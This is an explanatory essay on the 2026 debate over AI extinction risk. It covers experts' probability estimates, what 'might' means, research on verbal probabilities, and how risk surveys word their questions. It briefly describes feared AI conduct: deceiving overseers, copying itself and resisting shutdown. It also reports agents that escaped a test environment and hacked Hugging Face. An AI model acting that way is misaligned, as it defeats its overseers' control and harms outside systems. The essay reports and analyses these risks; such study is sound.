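# “It might happen”: reasoning about AI catastrophe when the probability is low, disputed and uncertain

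## What the dispute over AI catastrophe is about

The dispute over AI catastrophe is about whether artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, how probable that is, and what anyone should do about it. Researchers use the term "existential catastrophe" for human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. They have argued about these questions for years, mostly among themselves, but in September 2026 two posts on the social network X brought the argument to a mass audience.

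On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". About an hour and a half later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Common Dreams reported that he also called the risk from present models low, and GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

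Coxon's thread drew over 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). On September 9 he was on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Objections followed almost as quickly. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such figures baseless, each one "a hunch with a percent sign". She also restated Hubinger's figure as a chance of extinction by 2030, the date Coxon used, although Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036.

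Some critics suspected the posts were marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Ball disagrees and believes both men are acting in good faith. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) treats the posts as good evidence of what people inside the companies believe. He thinks they are much weaker evidence of what will happen, because knowing how to train a model does not make anyone an expert on how wars go or how societies hold up.

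### Routes to a catastrophe

Coxon and Hubinger have in mind a route to catastrophe through loss of control, in which an AI system with goals its makers did not intend deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. Many who fear this expect recursive self-improvement to come first, with AI systems building better AI systems faster than people can check the results. A second route is deliberate misuse, where an AI system obeys a user who wants to obtain a biological weapon or attack power grids. A third is gradual loss of power, as people and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any user intending harm.

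In the industry's slang, a person's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

### Three positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known holder of the view that catastrophe is likely. Shendruk's table of September 2026 lists him at above 95%, though she doesn't date the figure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board on September 9, 2026, holds a conditional version of this view. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently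 lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Neither statement gives his overall probability of catastrophe, which would also depend on how likely he thinks it is that someone builds superintelligence without that alignment.

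Most of the estimates in the news are well below Yudkowsky's. Hubinger's was above 10% in September 2026, and Hinton gave 10% to 20% on CNN on August 12, 2026. Windows Central quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying on September 17, 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Taken at face value, estimates of 10% to 25% mean that these men think things will probably turn out all right but find the remaining chance alarming. They still count as concerned researchers, a label for anyone who gives AI catastrophe a substantial probability, usually several percent or more.

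Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks catastrophe is possible but improbable. Earlier in 2026 he called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In an interview reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published on October 1, he said he was not worried "at all". Asked about OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, he blamed the engineers, saying that the agents had done what they were told and that the test environment was poorly secured. Coxon had cited the same incident on CNN as a reason for fear. Marcus also thinks the risks from AI are real but does not find extinction by 2030 credible. He argues that even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted power, someone would still have to explain how that would lead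 to the death of every human, and he has never seen that done well.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes an earlier step in the argument. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated upward without limit. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and learns about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a good argument for a ceiling just below human level. He adds that Pinker has expected progress to stall since 2019, and that later models did what Pinker doubted they would. Alexander clearly has the stronger case on progress, but his reply does not close the gap Marcus identified, because showing that AI will become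 more intelligent than people does not show that it will kill everyone.

The third position is that nobody can rule out a catastrophe and nobody has a usable probability for one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the scholars most associated with it. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In a passage Shendruk quotes, they write that extinction forecasters have no knowledge, evidence or models that make "their hunches more credible than yours or ours". *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) adds that a percentage from someone with "alignment science" in his job title sounds to most people like an expert measurement, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

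The people who give the numbers partly agree with Gold. Hinton gave a probability of 10% to 20% in a CNN interview, but he also said there that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". People who don't give a number can still be worried. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, but he called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Gold also thinks AI poses serious risks, and he wants people to warn about them in words rather than numbers.

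The term "skeptic" covers both people who give AI catastrophe a low probability, such as LeCun, and people who think no one can give a probability worth acting on, such as Narayanan. The two views need different answers, because new evidence about AI might change LeCun's mind, while someone who thinks all such estimates are worthless will first want to see a better method of making them.

### What a number like 10% means

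Ball complains that taking a figure out of thin air "is not how probabilities work". He is right about many probabilities, such as the chance of dying in a plane crash, which is calculated from a long record of flights. AI extinction has no such record. But "probability" has a second standard meaning, degree of belief, and Hubinger was using it in that sense ("I personally think").

Suppose eight of ten forecasters give a 1% probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the other two give 50%. A forecaster who says 1% finds extinction about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of a hundred. The rules of probability require her to give 99% to no extinction by 2100, and they don't let her give extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100. But they allow an answer of 50% as well as 1%, so the critics are right that probability theory doesn't determine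 which probability to give. The forecasters' numbers still have meaning, though how much evidence supports them is open to dispute.

It often helps to write a probability p as odds, p/(1−p). The odds for 1% are 1/99, or about 0.01, and for 50% they are 1, so the two camps are a factor of 99 apart. Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them. Say all ten forecasters learn of a test result that is three times as probable in a world headed for extinction as in one that is not. Each should then triple her odds:

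- 1% has odds of 1/99, which become 3/99, or about 2.9%.
- 50% has odds of 1, which become 3, or 75%.

Everyone is now more worried, but the camps' estimates still differ by a factor of 99. People who start far apart can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree.

A forecaster is calibrated if, over many predictions, the things she calls 10% probable happen about one time in ten. Calibration is the usual check on degrees of belief, but it needs many resolved questions, and extinction is only one. If humanity survives to 2100, forecasters who put the chance of extinction by then at 1% will have given survival a probability of 99%, and those who said 50% will have given it 50%, so the outcome will favor the first group by only about two to one. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Any evidence about who is calibrated therefore has to come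 from other questions.

Eight of the ten forecasters answered 1% and two answered 50%, and the single figure reported for the group depends on how their answers are combined. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is 1%. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is (8 × 1% + 2 × 50%) / 10 = 10.8%, which none of the ten believes. One newspaper could truthfully report that the typical forecaster puts the risk at 1%, and another that forecasters put it at nearly 11% on average. If the two worried forecasters moved from 50% to 99%, the median would stay at 1% and the mean would nearly double, to 20.6%.

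A single person can arrive at 10.8% by the same calculation. Someone might be 80% confident in a picture of the world where the risk is 1% and 20% confident in one where it is 50%. This is one way to understand Axios's remark that a 10% p(doom) inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A listener would learn more from the two pictures than from the combined figure.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so an estimate of it is only as reliable as the probabilities used. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths and a 10.8% chance to 864 million, excluding people not yet born. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he does not know how worried he ought to be, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he estimates that if mathematicians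 could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1% relative cut to a 10% risk would be 0.01 percentage points, or 800,000 expected lives saved.

### Possible, probable, and enough to act on

Much of the September argument went wrong because people were answering different questions: whether an AI catastrophe is possible, how probable it is, and whether that probability is high enough to act on.

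Nearly everyone quoted so far would agree that an AI catastrophe is possible, but that agreement carries very little information. Shendruk's table lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at ">0%", which is consistent with anything from one in a billion to near-certainty. Scribner described the Anthropic researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction, when one of them had just said more than one in ten. All ten imaginary forecasters agree that extinction is possible and disagree only about how probable it is.

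Whether to act is a separate question, and even a small probability of catastrophe can be enough to justify acting. Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. If she has forty years left to live, the jump shortens her life by 146 days on average. The example is convincing partly because it assumes that everyone in the taxi knows the risk is 1% and that waiting does almost no harm. Both assumptions are disputed in the case of AI.

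People also call for action without settling the probability. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed in 2023, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, argued in September 2026 that "even a 5% chance" of certain AI disasters is too great. He was setting a limit on acceptable risk, not estimating the actual risk. The disasters he named were milder than extinction: a bioweapon set loose, authoritarians entrenching their power, and a rogue AI taking down the economy.

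Skeptics also mix the question of how probable extinction is with the question of what deserves attention. Shendruk and Ball object that talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that AI is doing now. That may be a good reason to focus more on those harms, but it has no bearing on how probable extinction is. The computer scientist Cal Newport keeps the two questions separate. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become an existential risk on their own. But he still wants companies to stop racing to strengthen agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools, because of the lesser damage they could do.

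So the policy a person supports is a poor guide to how likely they think catastrophe is. Among the ten forecasters, one who puts the probability at 1% might favor a long pause in AI development, because she finds 80 million expected deaths intolerable and thinks little would be lost by pausing. Another who puts it at 50% might oppose a pause, because she expects less careful developers to carry on and take the lead.

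## Working out what a speaker means by “might”

Someone who says that AI might kill everyone tells her listeners very little about how probable she thinks it is. On the most common analysis among philosophers and linguists, "might" covers any chance above zero. But when other researchers have asked readers to pick a number for the word, they have most often picked 50%.

### The standard account and its rivals

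In "AI might kill everyone", the word "might" is an epistemic modal, a word about what is possible or necessary given some body of information. Dowell's *A Flexible Contextualist Account of Epistemic Modals* gives the basic form of the standard account, which builds on the work of the linguist Angelika Kratzer. The context picks out a body of information, and a "might" sentence is true if the event happens in at least some of the possibilities compatible with that information. Del Pinal explains in *Probabilistic semantics for epistemic modals* that the event's probability given the evidence only has to be greater than zero. Chances of one in a billion, 40% and 95% all meet that condition. But someone who believed the chance was 95% would normally say "probably", so listeners tend to infer from "might" that the speaker doesn't think the event is likely.

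On this account, "AI might kill everyone" is partly a statement about what the speaker knows. Someone who has never read anything about AI can truthfully say it, because nothing she knows rules out that outcome. The same statement is more informative from a specialist, because it tells us that she still can't rule out that outcome after twenty years of work.

It is also often unclear whose information counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* retells a case from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may be in a certain bay. A more careful reading would have shown that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking thinks the mate said something false, although nobody on board knew better. In *'Might' Made Right* (2011), Kai von Fintel and Thony Gillies try to explain such cases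 by arguing that context often doesn't settle whose information is meant. In *Epistemic Modals* (2010), MacFarlane defends a relativist alternative, on which the truth of a "might" claim depends on the information of whoever is judging it.

The same ambiguity can make sincere people think they disagree about AI more than they do. A researcher who says that AI might kill everyone may mean only that she cannot rule it out. Her audience may take her to mean that nothing her whole field knows rules it out. A critic who answers "no, it can't" may mean that anyone who examined the evidence properly would rule it out, which is the complaint one could make about the mate.

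Some linguists find the "greater than zero" condition too weak. On one rival view, the probability must exceed a threshold that depends on context, so a one-in-a-billion chance could fail to count. Del Pinal prefers to keep the threshold at zero but apply it only after setting aside abnormal possibilities, an idea he traces to Kratzer, who stressed possibilities of practical relevance. Defenders of the weak reading can appeal to how conversation works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dougherty and Rysiew's proposal that, because almost everything is possible in the weak sense, it would be odd to mention a possibility without a compelling reason to take it seriously. Listeners who hear "AI might kill everyone" and conclude that the speaker is worried are therefore not making a logical mistake, though they can't work out from any of these accounts how worried the speaker is.

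### What readers hear

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had labored over the wording with him and agreed to it, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

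Kent's remedy was a chart with five bands, from "almost certain" at about 93% down to "almost certainly not" at about 7%. He wanted to reserve "possible", "could", "may" and "might" for important matters on which the evidence supported no odds, and he banned modifiers like "serious". An analyst who followed his rule would use "might" to decline to estimate. Kent also noticed that "could" sometimes reports a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar. "AI could design a pathogen" has the same ambiguity. It may mean only that a system is able to design one, whether or not anyone will ever get it to do so.

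Most of his colleagues did not adopt the chart, and Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested how far they agreed without it. He asked people in the intelligence agencies and several policy staffs to give each of 41 expressions a percentage in steps of ten, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers answered. He counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most frequent one. "Probably" met that standard easily. "Might" did not, because only 66% of analysts and 59% of policy officers came within ten points of its most frequent answer, 50%. Answers for "could" and "possibly" also centred around 50%, with even less agreement.

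That 50% is less informative than it looks because Wark recorded the average when a respondent marked several adjacent figures. He notes that Kent's own range for "possible", 10% to 90%, would have been recorded as 50. So a 50 in his table may come from someone who thinks "might" means even odds or someone who thinks it means almost anything.

Some later experiments use sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which officially defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had 223 volunteers read 13 such sentences and give, for each, a best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group got no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions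 at any time. Only 3% of readers without guidance and 6% of those with the table gave "very likely" a range entirely above 90%. For "very unlikely", about half the readers in each group gave a range entirely above 10%.

A larger study repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) says that readers in every sample took the statements to be closer to 50% than intended. Readers did better when the number was printed beside the word each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Fordham Now, this doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

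If the pull toward 50% carries over to AI, when a skeptic calls catastrophe "very unlikely" and means one in a thousand, many listeners will think of a figure above 10%, which is about where Hubinger put it. But nobody in these experiments was reading about extinction. Budescu and his coauthors cite earlier work by Patt and Schrag showing that people interpret probability words differently depending on how severe the event is, so the distortion could well be larger or smaller for AI.

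The choice between "can" and "will" causes a separate problem. In four experiments, Teigen and Filkuková (2013, *Can > Will*) showed participants how a quantity varied and asked them to complete sentences about it. Given laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people said that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range, which few batteries reached. In a fifth experiment, people took "can" statements to describe probable outcomes. So speakers use "can" for extreme, and therefore rare, outcomes, which listeners then take to be likely.

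The same person can call a rare outcome "possible" and then overestimate its probability. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, describe a climate study in which participants saw data where a sea-level rise of 45 cm had a frequency of 10%, and chose that rise as the "possible" one. When asked afterwards how likely it was, they said 50%. The preference for extreme outcomes depends on the word, however. When Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British adults choose their own expressions for the battery problem and a similar one about shrinking jeans, only about 15% of the usable sentences named an extreme outcome. People still overestimated the probability of the outcome they chose.

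Harms from AI also range from fraud to extinction, and a speaker who says what AI "can" or "could" do will naturally name one at the extreme end. A listener who hears this as a forecast of a probable event makes the mistake that the experiments would lead us to expect.

Even a carefully chosen word for a low probability conveys more than the probability. In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found that people see less scientific consensus behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one described as having "a small probability". A skeptic and a concerned researcher who both put the risk at 5% could leave an audience with quite different impressions if the skeptic says that catastrophe is unlikely and the researcher says that there is a small chance of it.

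Kent's chart and the IPCC's vocabulary are also too coarse around the low probabilities where the AI dispute begins. Kent's lowest band runs from roughly 2% to 12%, with only "impossibility" beneath it. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%. Neither has separate words for one in a thousand and one in a billion, so a skeptic who wants to say which she means has to use a number.

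### Why a skeptic might choose the word

Sometimes the speaker has looked for a reason to rule out catastrophe and not found one. Marcus comes close to this position in his September 2026 post. He complains that nobody has explained well how a superintelligence would kill everyone. That is a reason to give the event a low probability, but it doesn't prove that no explanation exists, and he doesn't claim it does.

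Other speakers seem to have a small number in mind but leave it out. When LeCun said earlier in 2026 that an AI catastrophe was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", he was ranking two probabilities, which is hard to do without a rough idea of both. But listeners can't work out his figure for AI without knowing his figure for nuclear war. If he puts nuclear war at 10% this century, "a lot less" could still mean 1% for AI, but if he puts it at 0.1%, his figure for AI is well below 0.1%.

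Narayanan and Kapoor decline on principle to give a probability. In the passage Shendruk quoted in September 2026, they deny that anyone's hunch about extinction is better than anyone else's, and on that view attaching even a small percentage to "might" would be misleading. This is close to Kent's rule for "possible". It would be a mistake to assume they privately believe in some low figure.

Someone who is thinking in centuries can agree that an AI catastrophe "might" happen without feeling any urgency. Scott Alexander's May 2015 Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, quotes LeCun describing questions about the singularity, the point at which machines advance beyond human understanding, as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". In a longer answer quoted there, LeCun called an AI uprising "very unlikely and very far in the future". 80,000 Hours' *Why experts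 and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that even skeptics in one project saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over 1,000 years.

The last reason is that people risk embarrassment by sounding certain, which is the hardest reason to establish because few would admit to it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, likes to recall the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared that nobody would ever feasibly extract atomic energy. Less than twenty-four hours later, Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists don't want to repeat Rutherford's mistake, and "very unlikely" is safer to say than "impossible". LeCun's statements from before May 2015 fit this explanation. He was dismissive in the science-fiction remark, but when asked to clarify he said that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines".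 He may equally have believed both things all along. Kent saw the same weakness in intelligence analysts, himself included, and accused them of seeking expressions that conveyed a definite meaning but absolved them of responsibility for it.

Guessing at motives doesn't settle who is right, because a person can have a bad reason for choosing a word and still be correct about the risk. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, looks for the root causes of skepticism and compares it with other kinds of scientific skepticism, while some critics of Coxon and Hubinger attribute their warnings to marketing. Sorting the reasons is useful because they call for different follow-up questions. One could ask LeCun for a figure, but Narayanan would reject the request.

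### Who hedges and who doesn't

Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe often use words like "might", so such words don't mark a speaker as a skeptic. On September 8, 2026, Coxon claimed only that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030, which someone who puts the chance at one in a million could also say. Russell has written of "perhaps even species-ending problems". Christiano forecasts that if superintelligence is built without better alignment, people "will" lose control of it and most of them "could" die. He is evidently more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths, so a headline that presented both as equally likely would misreport him.

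Some skeptics do say flatly that it won't happen, at least in their headlines. Marcus's post is titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but the claim he rejects as not credible is extinction by 2030. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni gave an article the equally flat title *No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, but that is a claim about what experts believe, which he supported with a survey of their opinions. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* is a reply to his article. Alexander found a sharper mismatch between headline and speaker in the coverage of Eric Horvitz, then a research chief at Microsoft. One profile had the headline *Out Of Control AI Will Not Kill Us, Believes Microsoft Research Chief*, but in a longer interview with the American broadcaster NPR, Horvitz declined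 to call the singularity ridiculous and said he had "mixed feelings".

LeCun is the clearest example of a skeptic who, in his own words, rejects the worry without hedging, since he said in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all". Strictly, though, that describes his level of concern, and a person can be wholly unworried about something while giving it a probability of one in a million.

Skeptics also hedge less in their reasons than in their conclusions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In its paraphrase, LeCun reasons that everyone will have a personal AI assistant and that it will block manipulative AI systems the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Both forecasts use "will", and an opponent can dispute them directly, which is usually more productive than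 arguing over whether catastrophe "might" happen.

### Did the two sides want the same things?

If "might" conveys so little about probability, a listener could ignore the word and look at what the speaker recommends. Alexander tried this in 2015 and found that skeptics and believers recommended almost the same thing. As he described it, both groups thought that a few bright people should probably start on the preliminary aspects of the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. Skeptics put more emphasis on the second point and believers on the first.

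Alexander's best evidence was what the skeptics said when someone asked them at length. LeCun wanted ethics panels for AI, like the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s. Horvitz thought that even a small chance of the more alarming scenarios justified some preparation. The believers did not have the shortest timelines, either. In a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Alexander noted that Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the worry, expected it significantly later.

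Alexander based this observation on a handful of quotations he chose, and he qualified it. He saw "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act", which he traced mostly to whether people could deal with the problem when they came to it or would lose control after a sudden jump in capability. So although the two sides agreed on a first step that required very little, they disagreed about how much time there was to take the next one.

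By 2026 that first step is long past. Anthropic has a researcher who leads its alignment work, and hardly anyone disputes that a few bright people should study the problem. The argument is now about measures that would require large sacrifices, and on these the two sides no longer agree. Yudkowsky, whom Alexander would have counted among the believers, now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, the kind of ban that both sides once called foolish. LeCun blamed the July break-in at Hugging Face on poor security, which suggests that the remedy is better engineering rather than a halt.

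Some overlap remains, but it no longer follows the line between skeptics and believers. Newport doubts the risk of extinction, yet he wants companies to stop racing to strengthen their agents, a bigger demand than any Alexander's believers made in 2015. Judging by these few prominent people, Alexander's observation fairly described a period when the only proposals were modest, but it no longer describes the debate.

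### Four questions for anyone who says "might"

A listener can usually get past the word with four questions:

1. Which event do you mean?
2. By when?
3. Is the probability above or below 1 in 100, and above or below 1 in 10,000?
4. What would you do differently because of it?

Speakers tend to leave out what the first and the last ask for. Koçak and colleagues sorted the premises in the podcast arguments they studied by type and found that speakers had stated about 95% of their forecasts outright, but had left unstated about 40% of their definitions and slightly more of their value judgments. Two guests could thus exchange explicit forecasts while one meant extinction and the other meant mass unemployment.

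The third question requires only a comparison, because many people who won't name a probability will say whether it is higher or lower than some other one. The two cut-offs sort speakers into three groups. Above 1 in 100, a speaker's view approaches that of the concerned researchers, whatever she calls herself. Below 1 in 10,000, she is using "might" for something she considers remote. Neither Kent's chart nor the IPCC's terms can single out the range between the two. Someone like Narayanan may refuse even this comparison. A speaker who refuses belongs with the skeptics who reject such numbers, and the fourth question becomes the important one.

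Horvitz told NPR that the stakes were high enough that, even if there was only "a low, small chance of some of these kinds of scenarios", it was "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". It is unclear which scenarios he meant. The interviewer had been talking about the singularity and about an off switch for a computer that can redesign itself, and neither has to involve anyone's death. Horvitz gave no date. "Low, small" could mean 3% or one in a million, and by saying "even if there was" he avoided claiming that there was any chance at all.

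He answers only the fourth question, saying he would invest time and effort. That reveals little about the third, because a modest research effort is easy to justify whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. To learn more, the interviewer would have had to ask whether he would do something expensive, such as holding back a profitable product for a year.

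## Wording the question: event, time horizon and answer scale

To replace someone's "might" with a number, a researcher has to write a question that specifies an event, a date by which it would happen, and a form for the answer, such as a percentage. Researchers have made all three choices differently, so part of the gap between published estimates of AI risk comes from differences in the questions rather than from disagreement about the risk.

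### The event

The most severe event that researchers ask about is literal extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or another danger, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed FRI's research director about the two events the organizers chose. These were human extinction and what they called a catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) within five years.

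How much experts and superforecasters disagree depends on the event they are asked about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert puts the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster puts it at 1%. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the figures are 20% and 9%. The experts' median is six times the superforecasters' for the first event but only about twice as high for the second.

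*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is broader than extinction alone and close to the usual meaning of "existential catastrophe". Lead author Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she wanted to include scenarios that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. She concedes that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and she sees some evidence that extinction's share is low.

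Grace's team also wrote three versions of this question and gave each to a random part of the sample. The first asks about "future AI advances" in general, with no date. The second counts only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems, which excludes deliberate misuse. The third adds "within the next 100 years". A newspaper could report an answer to any of the three as "the risk of extinction from AI".

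Other researchers use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be by 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome if nobody took additional measures. According to the University of Queensland's press release (2026), "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Because any one of these was enough, the result doesn't mean that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths.

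The money threshold is not very high. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five years at that level would total about $100 billion. The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech puts the most severe physical harms in a single level, ">1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity". A million deaths and eight billion deaths get the same score, so no one can work out a probability of extinction from the answers.

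The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes the question with the lowest threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. It is the ninth survey of a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Event | Least harm that counts | Deadline | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Everyone dies | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament |
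| Extinction or similar disempowerment | Permanent loss of power, possibly with no deaths | None, or 100 years | Grace and colleagues |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | About 800 million deaths | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel |
| "Catastrophic" outcome | A million deaths, $100 billion, or an intangible harm | 2030 | MIT |
| Major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel |

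The median expert on the 2026 panel gave the major harm event a 62% chance by 2050. For the death of over 10% of humanity from AI by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. If a table listed all three figures as "expert estimates of AI disaster by 2050", they would seem to come from people who disagree by a factor of at least twelve, but they are one panel's answers about different events.

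An estimate for a smaller harm sets a ceiling on the probability of any larger harm that includes it. Extinction kills more than 50 people, so someone who gives 62% to the major harm event can't give AI-caused extinction by 2050 more than 62%. That is a very weak constraint, and some of these events don't include one another. Disempowerment and mass death, for example, can each happen without the other. AI systems could take permanent control of the world and leave everyone alive, or an engineered pandemic could kill 900 million people and society could then recover.

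A precise definition can still leave out outcomes that people fear. In a later study of AI risk, FRI defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse so deep that, for example, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition would exclude an AI takeover that left some humans alive in a booming economy they did not control.

The question must also specify what counts as caused by AI. For example, a terrorist might use a chatbot to design a virus that kills a billion people. Some members of the 2026 panel argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own. Two forecasters who expect the same pandemics could therefore give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

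### The time horizon

Two people who both say "10%" may differ a great deal if one means the next ten years and the other means this century. The simplest way to compare them is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly rate, or hazard, is h, the probability that the catastrophe happens within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−hT),

where exp(−hT) is the chance of getting through all T years without it. Turned around, the formula gives the rate that matches a stated probability: h = −ln(1 − P)/T. Counting from 2026,

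- 10% within ten years means h = 0.105/10, or about 1.05% a year;
- 10% by 2100 means h = 0.105/74, or about 0.14% a year.

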